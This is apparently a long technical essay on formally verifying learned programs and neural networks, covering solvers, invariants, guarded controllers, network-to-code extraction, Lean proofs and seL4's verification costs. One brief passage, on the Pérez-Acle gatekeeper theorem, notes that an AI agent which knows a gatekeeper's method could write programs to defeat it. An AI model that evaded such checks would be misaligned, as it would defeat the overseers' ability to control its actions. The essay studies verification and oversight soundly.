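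Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, gave the first explicit example, a machine with 7,910 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record was 432 states in August 2025, and several people, some using ChatGPT or Claude, lowered it to 215 in October 2026. Aaronson conjectures that ZF cannot settle even the value of S(20).

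The table of a 215-state machine takes about 4,200 bits, or half a kilobyte. We can use this machine as M in the program that runs M for as many steps as the list has elements. If ZF is consistent, the new program returns the right maximum for every list, but nobody can prove this in ZF. The statistical guarantee still holds. If we allow 800 bits for the rest of the code, the earlier formula bounds the population error at about 3.5% with 100,000 examples and 99% confidence.

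### Theorems about AI systems as checkers

Someone who believes that ZF is consistent can conclude that this program is correct, even though there is no proof in ZF. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, apply similar reasoning to an AI system that checks programs. Their definitions are strict:

- An accurate system never gives a false answer, though it may abstain.
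- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A human-level system has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can be all three. In the simplest version, the system A is deterministic, always stops, and judges whether programs halt on every input. Consider this program:

```
run A on this program's own text
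if A answers "always halts", loop forever
otherwise return 0
```

A would be wrong if it answered "always halts", so an accurate A never gives that answer, and the program returns 0. Anyone who trusts that A is accurate can therefore prove that the program halts, but A cannot give the correct answer.

This result applies to systems that may abstain, because A stays accurate here by abstaining. Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to systems that answer at random. They also extend it to other non-trivial semantic properties, provided that A always stops and that running A does not by itself give a program the property. Finally, they relax the accuracy requirement so that the probabilities a system reports need only be within 0.25 of the true ones. If such a system always stops, it must still abstain on some program that halts with probability at least 99%.

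The theorem has limited practical consequences. Under this definition, a system falls short of human level if it misses a single problem, and the problem in the proof is a program that contains the system itself. People can solve it because they assume A is accurate, which doesn't require better reasoning than A's. A different checker that made the same assumption could also certify the program. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that one could then write a new program to defeat that checker, and that programs that call a general-purpose AI system may not be far-fetched. But the theorem gives no reason to expect a checker to have to abstain on an ordinary sorting routine.

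Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide for every self-modifying system whether a safety property will survive the next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This conclusion is too strong if abstention is allowed, because a system could accept only modifications that come with a proof that they preserve the property. It would reject some safe modifications but could keep changing.

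Pérez-Acle's theorem, from November 2026, concerns a gatekeeper that decides which of an AI agent's programs may run. It assumes that the programs can use unlimited time and memory, that the rules depend only on visible behaviour, and that every verdict needs finite evidence that a machine can check. Under these assumptions, if a rule forbids an operation, the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by watching for that operation, but it cannot confirm every case of compliance. For confidentiality, and for a rule that every request must eventually get an answer, it can confirm neither every violation nor every case of compliance. For example, a program that has published a message for one value of the secret and nothing yet for the other may be leaking the secret or may just be slow.

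Pérez-Acle also tested how often the problem arises in 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, but running it for 128 steps caught every unsafe program. The difficulty is therefore rare in random code, although an agent that knows the gatekeeper's method could write programs to defeat it.

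The theorem rules out a gatekeeper that gives a correct verdict on every program, but it allows one that may abstain. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can admit every program it must admit, and no forbidden ones, exactly when some confirmable set contains all the required programs and no forbidden ones. The required programs can be a small part of the safe ones.

A checker that abstains on some correct programs can still be useful when the programs are learned, because the user needs only one program that does the job. If the checker abstains on a program that finds a maximum but contains a search through set theory, the learner can propose a plain loop instead, which returns the same answers and can be proved correct in a few lines.

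## Which learned programs can be checked automatically?

An automatic verifier turns a program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to a solver. If the solver proves them all, the program is correct on every allowed input, and nobody has to write out the proof. This works well for short programs made of simple parts, including some learned controllers. For language models, it has so far worked only on single layers, small circuits and specially rebuilt models.

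### The maximum program in a verifier

Take the learned program that starts m at 0, and a specification whose only precondition is that the list is non-empty. The postcondition is that m is at least as large as every element and equals one of them. The verifier cannot try every list, because lists can have any length. It needs a loop invariant, and it makes three checks:

- The invariant is true before the loop starts.
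- If it is true before a pass, it is true after that pass.
- If it is true when the loop ends, the postcondition follows.

None of these checks contains a loop.

The invariant "m is at least every element seen so far" passes all three checks for the first half of the postcondition. Before the loop, no elements have been seen, so nothing can violate it. For a pass that changes m, the solver looks for numbers m, v and x, where x is an earlier element, such that m ≥ x, v > m and v < x. No such numbers exist. If the pass doesn't change m, then m was already at least v.

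The second half needs something like "m is one of the elements seen so far". This fails the first check, because m starts at 0 before any elements have been seen. We could weaken it to "m is 0 or one of the elements seen so far", which passes the first two checks but fails the third. The solver can then produce a counterexample, such as the list containing only −5, with m equal to 0. If the precondition also required non-negative elements, the weaker invariant would be enough. If m were 0 at the end, every element would be both at most 0 and at least 0, so m would equal one of them.

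Starting m at the first number in the list makes the program correct for all integers. If that number counts as seen, "m is at least every element seen so far and is one of them" passes all three checks. The verifier also has to prove that a first number exists, so the list must be non-empty.

### Solvers and invariants

The solver in such a tool is usually an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which tries to determine whether any values of the variables make a formula true. The formula can include arithmetic, arrays and other data. To prove a statement, the verifier gives the solver its negation. If no values satisfy the negation, the statement is always true, and any values that do satisfy it are a counterexample. The solver may also fail to reach an answer, especially when a formula multiplies integer variables together.

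Abstract interpretation runs the program on descriptions of sets of values, such as intervals, and always makes each set large enough to include every value that could occur. In the original maximum program, m starts in the interval from 0 to 0. After one pass with an unknown v, m can be anything from 0 upwards, and further passes don't change this interval. The analysis therefore finds the invariant "m is never negative" without help. But an interval cannot represent the condition "m is one of the elements", so this analysis cannot prove the whole specification.

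Finding invariants is the hard step because an invariant must be true and also strong enough for the solver to prove that each pass of the loop preserves it. In the 2010 competition problem, a program computes the sum and maximum, m, of N numbers, and the goal is to prove that the sum is at most N × m. In the loop that starts m at 0, this is true after every pass, but the solver cannot prove that a pass preserves it. If N is 5, m is 3, the sum is 15 and the next element is 1, the pass raises the sum to 16, which is more than 5 × 3. The proposed invariant allows this situation, although no actual run reaches it, since four elements of at most 3 cannot add up to 15.

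The invariant that works is "the sum is at most m times the number of elements seen so far". A person sees this quickly, but a tool has to search for it, and no tool can find a suitable invariant for every correct program. A failed proof may therefore mean that the program is wrong, that the invariant is too weak, or that the solver ran out of time. Language models can now supply many of the invariants that verifiers such as Dafny and Verus need.

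### Controllers from 2018 and 2019

Control was an early test of verification for learned programs. A controller often contains no loop, since it just reads a few sensors and computes an action each time it runs.

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) presents the racing program that adjusts engine speed towards 0.44 or 0.40, using two of the 29 available sensors. Verma and colleagues proved that if the last few engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total, two successive acceleration commands differ by less than 0.49. We can almost check this by hand. The program multiplies changes in engine speed by at most 48.79, so they contribute at most about 0.29 to the difference. A switch between the two targets adds 3.97 × 0.04, or 0.16, and the remaining terms add less than 0.03.

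Verma and colleagues also proved limits on the size of the commands, but they concede that these limits are not very useful because the simulator already cuts commands off at narrower ones. Neither result guarantees that the car stays on the track. Proving that would require a model of how the car moves. The neural network that served as the teacher had three layers of 600 units, which made it too large for verifiers of the time.

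Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, proved something closer to what a user wants. Their method, VIPER, trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. Each internal node of the tree compares one measurement with a threshold, and each leaf gives an action. VIPER keeps the tree small by giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would do more harm. Its tree needed 769 nodes to play the video game Pong perfectly, while the tree from an earlier imitation method needed 7,967.

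Bastani and colleagues then verified a decision tree that controls the paddle in a simplified version of Pong, where the ball bounces off three walls and the paddle. They proved that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument then applies again, so the paddle never misses. Both the ball and the tree follow linear rules within each of a finite number of regions, so the 40 steps can be written as one formula of linear inequalities, which they checked with the SMT solver Z3.

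The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in 50 simulated games, but Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed this in one version by adding a node to the tree, and in another by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. Z3 then proved each version correct in under five seconds. The original network handled that starting position correctly, but nobody could tell whether it failed on others.

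The other results were more limited. For a cart balancing a pole, a tree with three nodes was enough, but the safety proof covered only ten time steps and a linear approximation of the physics. A tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes, and Bastani and colleagues reported no proof about it. Trees that large are also hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER for growing trees too deep for a person to follow, even though a verifier can check them.

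### A program that guards a network

The work discussed so far replaces the network with a program. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) instead keeps the network and guards it with a verified program.

One of their examples is a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. The network's actions guide a search for a much simpler controller, and the search returns this one:

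action = −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular velocity.

A constraint solver then searches for an invariant, which here is a region of angles and velocities. The region must contain every starting state and no unsafe state, and the program must never take the system out of it. These conditions correspond to the three checks for the maximum loop. The tool describes the region as the set of states where a polynomial is at most zero, and the solver searches for coefficients that satisfy the conditions.

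If the solver fails to find a region for all the starting states, the tool picks one starting state and shrinks the set of starting states around it until a proof succeeds. It then looks for a starting state that the proof does not cover and repeats the process with a new program. The result is a chain of if-then-else branches, each with its own verified region. When Zhu and colleagues limited the pendulum's swing to 23 degrees, the tool needed three branches.

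The guard uses the program and its region at every time step:

1. Using a model of the pendulum, it predicts the state that the network's action would lead to.
2. If that state is inside the verified region, the network's action goes ahead.
3. Otherwise, the guard takes the program's action.

If the pendulum is inside the region now, it stays inside in the second step because the guard has just checked that it will, and in the third because the solver proved that the program's action keeps it there. The same argument applies each time, so the pendulum stays inside forever. The proof assumes nothing about the network, so the system would stay safe even if the network output random numbers.

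Zhu and colleagues tested this on 15 control systems with 2 to 18 variables, including a quadcopter and a line of eight cars. Each system ran 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. Without the guard, the networks violated the safety condition in eight systems, with 8 to 371 failures in each. With the guard, there were no violations. In the 23-degree pendulum, the guard overrode the network 65 times in five million decisions and prevented all 60 failures.

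Guarding a network can also work better than replacing it with a program. The program alone took about 1,913 steps on average to bring the cart and pole to a steady state, compared with 681 for the guarded network. The guard added between 2% and 21% to the running time. The overhead was largest on the 18-variable system, where the guard intervened 93,703 times.

The choice of invariant again limited what the tool could prove. With degree-2 polynomials, it found no region for the pendulum within two hours, but with degree 4 it found one in 23 seconds. For the eight cars, the tool took about three minutes with degree 2 and nine minutes with degree 4, but exceeded the two-hour limit with degree 8.

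The guarantee also depends on the model of the physical system. Zhu and colleagues allow for disturbances of limited size, but they approximate continuous motion by steps of a hundredth of a second, and they note that this can be inaccurate when the motion is highly nonlinear. If a real pendulum's motion differs from the model by more than the allowed disturbance, the proof no longer applies. The guard also guarantees only safety, so the network may still fail at its task.

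A proof can instead include the network. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) divides such a proof into three parts, using the example of a car that must not hit the one in front. In the first part, a specialised solver shows that the network brakes hard enough whenever the gap and relative speed satisfy a given inequality. The network's inputs and outputs are rescaled numbers, so the second part translates this result into metres and seconds. The third part, which does not refer to the network, shows that any controller that brakes that hard avoids a collision.

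The guard needs only a proof of the third kind, because it checks each action while the system is running. Komendantskaya's approach avoids these runtime checks but requires proving a property of the network itself. It also relies on the solver being correct, and bugs and rounding errors have caused network verifiers to accept false statements. One remedy is for the solver to output evidence that a much smaller program can check. A team led by Desmartin built such a checker for the network verifier Marabou and proved it correct.

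### Turning a network into code

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a more ambitious use of verification in *Provably safe systems* (2023). A neural network would learn a skill, automated tools would then extract what it had learned as ordinary code, and developers would verify that code and deploy it in place of the network.

In *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Tegmark and others present MIPS, a method they call a modest first step. MIPS trains recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each item to the next. It looks for the smallest network that makes no mistakes in testing, then simplifies that network's weights without changing what the network computes.

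MIPS next looks for whole numbers or bits in the hidden state. In a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states form four tight clusters, one for each combination of the output bit and the carry bit. MIPS tries all 24 ways of matching the clusters to pairs of bits and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Once the states are discrete, the network amounts to a lookup table, and MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces it. For addition, it found the method children learn at school, in which the carry is 1 if at least two of the three incoming bits are 1. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, although they had to do this part by hand.

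MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks on short lists of numbers or bits. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 from examples, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The benchmark excluded tasks that the networks had failed to learn. MIPS failed to solve the very familiar task of finding the largest number seen so far in a list. Some of its failures occurred because the hidden states were too noisy to give a perfect lookup table, and others because the network stored information as continuous quantities instead of whole numbers. Trying every way to match clusters to bits also quickly becomes impractical, since four bits already allow about 21 trillion matches.

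Language models have since become much better at the same job. MIPS failed to extract a program for balanced brackets, but in Singhal and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-Thinking with tools wrote a perfect one from 200 examples. If a skill can be recovered from examples alone, there is little reason to analyze a network's internals to find it.

Larger networks, such as the transformers behind most language models, are much harder to check. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) proves that, under a simplifying assumption, a transformer like GPT-2 has an exactly equivalent program in a small programming language for processing sequences. But the program's size grows exponentially with the transformer's. The method therefore simplifies the program and tests whether it still behaves like the network, which doesn't guarantee that the two are equivalent.

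In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replace only some of a transformer's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier words affect the current one. A language model writes Python programs that imitate individual heads, and the researchers select the best by testing them on new text. When they replaced a quarter of the heads in each of three models, average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 16% in the best case. Performance on several question-answering tests held up. However, a proof about a program does not apply to the head that the program approximates.

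### Rebuilding a model so that a solver can check it

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) modified a model so that a solver could verify part of it. The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, roughly 124 million parameters. Somani trained it with simpler arithmetic, removed its normalisation layers and replaced some attention heads with short programs. The verified part has three connections and determines whether a closing quotation mark should be single or double.

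The solver proved that this circuit makes the right choice on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that each connection is necessary for at least some of them. It also proved that the choice stays the same under any sufficiently small change to the circuit's final internal values. All the checks took 67 seconds. Running the circuit on the 1,280 prompts would have been enough to test its choices, so the solver was most useful for checking the internal changes, because there are infinitely many of them.

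Choosing between a square and a curly closing bracket sounds like almost the same task, but Somani had to keep all 144 attention heads to get a circuit that reproduced the required behaviour exactly. Similar tasks can therefore differ greatly in how much of a network a proof has to cover.

After Somani replaced a smaller model's attention heads with programs, further training restored the model's accuracy by routing information around them. A proof about those programs would have covered code that the model no longer needed. Somani prevented such rerouting in the larger model by freezing every parameter outside the programs' own connections. The resulting guarantee applies to this rebuilt model on the 1,280 prompts, not to the original model or to other text.

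### Shorter proofs from better explanations

We can also try to prove how accurate a network is without converting it into code. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for small transformers that find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 of these transformers, whose average accuracy was 99.92%.

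Running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs is one valid proof. Gross and colleagues found shorter proofs by working out how the network operates. The network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copies the number with the most attention.

This explanation reduces the number of cases to check. The network combines its inputs by a weighted average, so two different smaller numbers together do no more harm than the worse of them would do alone. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. An even shorter proof uses the fact that numbers far below the largest get little attention. It treats them all alike, assuming that each does as much harm as the worst one could.

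Each simplification replaces an exact calculation with a worst case, so the certified accuracy falls:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers and bound parts separately | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | about 2 million | 34.9% |

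The difference between the last two rows comes from simple algebra. Suppose a quantity is the sum of two terms that both depend on y. Taking the worst case of each term separately lets y take different values in the two terms, which is impossible. Gross and colleagues move the part of the second term that depends mainly on y into the first, so most of y's effect is calculated using a single value of y. This doubles the certified accuracy without making the proof much longer.

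Small errors that nobody can explain are a more serious obstacle. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of several matrices in the network by its main pattern, the errors were small and largely cancelled out in practice. But a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of errors, and the resulting error limit was orders of magnitude too large. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer.

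For average accuracy alone, testing does better than compact proofs. If a network is right on 99.92% of 10,000 random inputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives 99% confidence that its accuracy is at least 98.4%. Compact proofs remove the 1% chance of an unlucky sample, but they certify a lower accuracy. Their main use so far has been to grade explanations of how a network works, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used these bounds to compare rival explanations of how small networks learn to combine operations such as permutations, and its own explanation gave the tightest bounds.

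Later work tries to generate the explanations automatically. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to build a compact proof from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the original network's internal activity as a combination of a few features. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the bounds were informative within a single layer of one type but vacuous for the whole model. Some of the error arises because the proof treats features separately even though they interact. Training the crosscoder to concentrate each unit's activity in one feature raised that feature's average share from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, which reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

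In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) check whether such descriptions remain accurate when the input changes slightly. For GPT-2, they certify an upper bound on the gap between one layer's computation and its interpretable substitute, over a region of internal values based on replacing words with synonyms. The bound was much larger in the later layers. Attacks also found large errors there, so overestimation by the verifier was not the only cause. Retraining one substitute with verification in mind cut its bound by about 90%, but the proof could still guarantee only that two or three of its 20 most active features would stay among the top 20.

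These certificates cover one layer at a time because the verifier could not track the inputs through the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) likewise reports that methods that track whole sets of inputs have not been extended to pretrained transformers, even for properties of the output alone. Its own method certifies an internal mechanism for inputs near a given one, which is much narrower than certifying correct behaviour on all inputs.

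### Are programs easier to verify than networks?

There is good evidence that small decision-tree controllers are easier to check than neural networks. In the full version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far each of five game states could shift before the tree changed its action. Each calculation took under three seconds. For a neural policy, Reluplex, a leading network verifier at the time, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The results for the tree were also more precise.

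But a trained network is also a program, usually a long one made of additions, multiplications and simple choices. The number of choices largely explains the difference. A binary tree with 31 nodes has 16 leaves, so a single decision has 16 cases. If each of 1,800 units in a network can be on or off, there are up to 2^1,800 combinations. Many never occur, and verifiers can rule out large groups at once, but the worst case remains far beyond what they can check. A small network can still be easier to check than a large program, and Reluplex had already proved several properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions.

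Long programs are manageable to verify if they consist of separate parts. A verifier can prove once that a sorting function meets its specification, then rely on that specification wherever the function is used. Training does not divide a network into such parts. Somani, for example, found that the bracket task needed every attention head.

Replacing a network with verified code therefore depends on whether what the network does has a short or modular description. Binary addition and keeping a pendulum upright both have one, but nobody has found one for the general abilities of a language model. Even the compact codes of Qiu and colleagues take roughly one bit per parameter, or about 125 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters. These codes record how to rebuild the network instead of dividing it into parts with specifications. Better methods may still find such parts, but experiments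 so far have not shown that they exist.

A guard avoids this difficulty because it doesn't need a description of the network's skill, only a safe region, a simple fallback that stays inside it, and a model that predicts the result of each action. Two measurements and an equation of motion are enough for the pendulum, but nobody knows how to write down the safe region for an assistant that gives medical advice, or how to predict what a patient will do with its answer.

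## What do interactive theorem provers give, and what do they cost?

An automatic verifier works best when a solver can find the whole proof itself. For larger programs and stronger specifications, people use an interactive theorem prover such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. A person or a language model builds the proof step by step, and a small program called the kernel checks it. Users can prove almost any true property they can state if they can find a proof, but finding one has usually taken far more work than writing the program.

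### How a kernel checks a proof

Lean and Rocq treat a proposition as a type and a proof as a program of that type. In ordinary programming, a type such as "whole number" describes the values an expression can have. In Lean, the statement a ≤ c is also a type, and its values are the proofs that a ≤ c. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

In Lean, the transitivity of ≤ is a function that takes a proof of a ≤ b and a proof of b ≤ c and returns a proof of a ≤ c. If someone passes it proofs of a ≤ b and d ≤ c instead, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the proof. Checking a proof is therefore the same as checking that a program's functions receive arguments of the right types.

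Isabelle's kernel contains a fixed set of inference rules, and the rest of the system can create a theorem only by calling them. Even a procedure that applies a million rules must therefore apply each one validly.

Most people build such proofs with tactics, which are commands that each construct part of the proof, instead of writing them out in full. Some tactics start an induction or split a problem into cases, and others search for a complete argument. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) compares tactics to chess moves, because some lead nowhere and the prover then backtracks and tries others. A wrong tactic either leaves something unproved or produces a proof that the kernel rejects. It can waste hours, but it cannot make a false theorem pass unless the kernel has a bug or the proof relies on a false axiom.

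### The maximum program in Lean

Here is the repaired maximum program, which starts m at the first number in the list, with a proof that it is correct:

```
def largest (m : Int) : List Int → Int
  | []      => m
  | v :: vs => if m < v then largest v vs else largest m vs

theorem largest_correct (l : List Int) : ∀ m : Int,
    (largest m l = m ∨ largest m l ∈ l) ∧
    m ≤ largest m l ∧ (∀ x ∈ l, x ≤ largest m l) := by
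  induction l with
  | nil => intro m; simp [largest, Int.le_refl]
  | cons v vs ih =>
    intro m
    by_cases h : m < v
    · have ⟨found, top, rest⟩ := ih v
      simp [largest, h]
      exact ⟨Or.inr found, Int.le_trans (Int.le_of_lt h) top, top, rest⟩
    · have ⟨found, top, rest⟩ := ih m
      simp [largest, h]
      exact ⟨found.elim Or.inl (fun k => Or.inr (Or.inr k)),
        top, Int.le_trans (Int.not_lt.mp h) top, rest⟩
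```

The function replaces the loop with recursion. It takes the first number, m, and a list, l, of the remaining numbers, so the input always contains at least one number. If l is empty, the function returns m. Otherwise, it compares m with the next number, v, and continues with the larger of the two. Lean accepts the definition because each recursive call receives a shorter list, which guarantees that the function stops.

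The theorem is that the result is either m or an element of l, and is at least as large as m and every element of l. The proof is by induction on the list. If the list is empty, the result is m and the claim is immediate. If the first number is v, the induction hypothesis, `ih`, gives the claim for the rest of the list with any starting value. If m is less than v, the function continues with v, so the result is at least v, which is more than m. Otherwise, the function continues with m, so the result is at least m, which is at least v.

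The theorem has to cover every m because the program changes m, and an induction hypothesis about only one starting value would not apply once m became v. This general statement serves as the loop invariant, which users of automatic verifiers often have to write too. But the Lean user also supplies the induction and three things a solver would have searched for: the split on whether m is less than v, the starting value for the hypothesis in each case, and the chain of inequalities.

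The faulty program amounts to calling the function on the whole list with m equal to 0. For that call, the first part of the theorem guarantees only that the result is 0 or an element of the list.

### What users still have to trust

The theorem is about a mathematical function on whole numbers of unlimited size. To conclude that a computer will return the right maximum, a user has to trust several other things:

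- the kernel and the axioms of its logic
- the specification, which has to express what the user wants
- the model of the programming language, which defines what each instruction does
- the compiler, which has to preserve that behaviour in machine code
- the hardware

The kernel is the easiest of these to check. *seL4*, an article about an operating-system proof in Isabelle, estimates that a skeptic could write an independent proof checker in a few hundred lines. Lean already has several independent kernels, written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. The Lean team pointed out in a 2026 presentation that disagreements between them expose bugs that no single kernel would catch.

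The other items vary from project to project. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the machine. Its developers proved that its C code follows a formal specification. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, that proof assumes that the start-up code, the processor's cache management and a few hundred lines of assembly are correct, and that no device overwrites the system's memory directly. A separate proof that secrets do not leak does not cover timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

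Further proofs can shorten the list. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, which translates a large subset of C into machine instructions. Leroy proved in Coq, now called Rocq, that CompCert either reports an error or produces code that behaves as the source program does. Any property of the source program's behaviour then also holds for the compiled code. At that stage the proof did not cover the parser, which reads the C text, or the assembler and linker, which produce the final file.

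Testing can fill a gap when a proof would be too hard. Pant describes Cedar, a language for access rules, whose developers wrote a model in Lean, which has a proof, and the working version in Rust. To check that the two match, they run both every night on about 100 million random inputs and compare the results. If one night's inputs are independent and every result agrees, the counting argument for short programs gives 99% confidence that the two versions disagree on at most about one in 22 million inputs from the same distribution.

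Trusting an automatic verifier requires most of the same assumptions. But a tool such as Dafny relies on a large solver and a large translator that turns annotated code into formulas, rather than on a small kernel. A bug in the solver or the translator can make a false statement pass. The Lean team also reports that proofs found by solvers tend to be brittle, so a minor edit to the code can make the solver fail. Leonardo de Moura, who created the solver Z3, started Lean partly for this reason.

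Interactive theorem provers and automatic solvers overlap. Lean's `grind` tactic searches much as a solver does, but produces an ordinary proof for Lean's kernel to check. The developers of seL4 used two solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, to compare the machine code with the C code, so on some processors they no longer have to assume that the compiler is correct. They acknowledge that these solvers give less assurance than Isabelle.

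A smaller trusted base does not have to make checking slower. Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier built in Lean, used to take about three times as long as Dafny. After the Lean team rebuilt the framework it runs on, Velvet was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks in preliminary tests.

### The labour behind seL4 and CompCert

seL4 gives the best record of what a large proof costs. Its developers described the system at three levels: an abstract specification of what each operation does, a more detailed one of how it does it, and the C code. They then proved that every step the C code can take matches a step that the detailed specification allows, and that every step of the detailed specification matches one that the abstract specification allows.

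Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives the research group's own figures for 2009, when it first completed the proof. The proof covered 7,500 of the system's 8,700 lines of C. It was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of C, and the whole project took about 25 person-years.

Other accounts give smaller numbers because they count less:

- The 25 person-years include design, documentation and programming. Heiser (2009) divides them into 2 for the design, 12 for verifying seL4 and 10 for general proof frameworks, with a few months for writing and testing the C code.
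- Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give 2.2 person-years for the system and 20.5 for the proof. About 9 of the 20.5 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse.
- The 200,000 lines include those libraries and some proofs that a tool generated. The proofs that connect the three levels come to about 165,000 lines.
- He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, who trained models to prove seL4's lemmas, put the project at about 20 person-years and over 100,000 lines. The 20 years match the cost of the proof alone, and the line count is a loose lower limit.

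Most of the work went into establishing invariants, which took 80% of the 8 person-years spent linking the two specifications. Linking the detailed specification to the C code took less than 3 person-years. An invariant about one list in memory can involve the whole system, because the proof has to show that no other operation damages the list.

*Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) reports that CompCert took 50,000 lines of Coq and 4 person-years. That is 12,500 lines per person-year, compared with about 10,000 for the seL4 proof. The comparison is rough because Leroy wrote most of the compiler itself in Coq, and a line of Coq is not equivalent to a line of Isabelle.

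Both projects were early and had to develop many of their own methods. The 2014 seL4 paper estimates that a similar system would take 8 person-years to build and verify and would cost $127 per line of code, compared with $362 for the original. An industry rule of thumb puts high-level security certification, which gives less assurance, at $1,000 per line. But *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports that the seL4 approach cost about five times as much as good ordinary engineering.

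For that money, the developers found 144 bugs in the C code through verification, beyond the 16 that testing and early use had revealed. Later proofs also became easier. Proving that no program can change data without permission took only 7.4 person-months, because the developers could prove it for the abstract specification and then extend the result to the C code. They estimate that proving it directly for the C code would have taken ten times as long.

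Proofs also tend to grow faster than the statements they prove. In six Isabelle projects, four of them parts of seL4, Klein and colleagues found that a proof's length grew roughly with the square of the number of definitions its statement used, so doubling the definitions would make the proof about four times as long. The pattern held for only about 50 of some 200 articles in an Isabelle archive, though the best-fitting ones were mostly about verifying software. It suggests that learned programs with small specifications will tend to have shorter proofs, but a short program can still need a long proof, as the five-state Turing machine Skelet #17 does.

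### When the code changes

A proof is about one particular program, so a change to the program can invalidate it. The cost of repairing the proof depends less on how many lines change than on how many invariants the change affects. The seL4 developers recorded these examples:

| Change | Work to write it | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2 to 3 days |
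| New operation that combines a few existing ones | 1 day | less than a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several months | 1.5 to 2 years |

The figures in the table are for one person's work. Another change, which added a single-use permission that lets one program reply to another, affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify. The system had previously created and deleted permissions only under tight restrictions. It creates the new permission during a call and deletes it after one use, which broke key invariants about how the system used permissions.

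Proof work continues for as long as the software is in use. By the time of *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, the seL4 proofs had grown to more than 600,000 lines as the developers added security properties, features and support for more processors. Ryan Barry's abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026) reports that extending the security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors required new proof techniques, because some data can stay in the registers when the processor switches between programs. New versions of the prover also create work. CompCert has released updates for successive versions of Coq and Rocq, most recently in February 2026. In return, developers rarely have to fix bugs in the verified code.

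Language models are making this maintenance easier. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) describes using a coding agent to write a small satisfiability solver and its proof in Rocq. When the code changed, the agent was good at updating the proofs, including adding missing lemmas in other files. Using the agent was considerably faster than writing the program and proof by hand, but Spiwack thinks writing only the program by hand would have been faster still. Spiwack estimates that generating the proofs cost roughly 100 times as much as generating the code.

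### Does verified code run more slowly?

A proof adds no instructions to a program, because the computer doesn't run the proof. Verified code may still be slow if its developers added checks, chose a simpler method to make the proof easier, or left out optimisations that would have required more proof.

The most important measure of a microkernel's speed is how quickly it passes a message between programs. In seL4, this took 224 processor cycles before anyone had verified the fast route through the code. Verification uncovered a few errors in rare cases, and the checks that fixed them raised the figure to 259 cycles. Further work reduced it to 227. OKL4, a related system whose developers hand-wrote this part in assembly, took 206 cycles on the same hardware. The fastest unverified version of seL4 took 188, so the verified one was about 21% slower. Klein and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle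 to verifying the faster version, but each new optimisation saves less time and still needs a proof.

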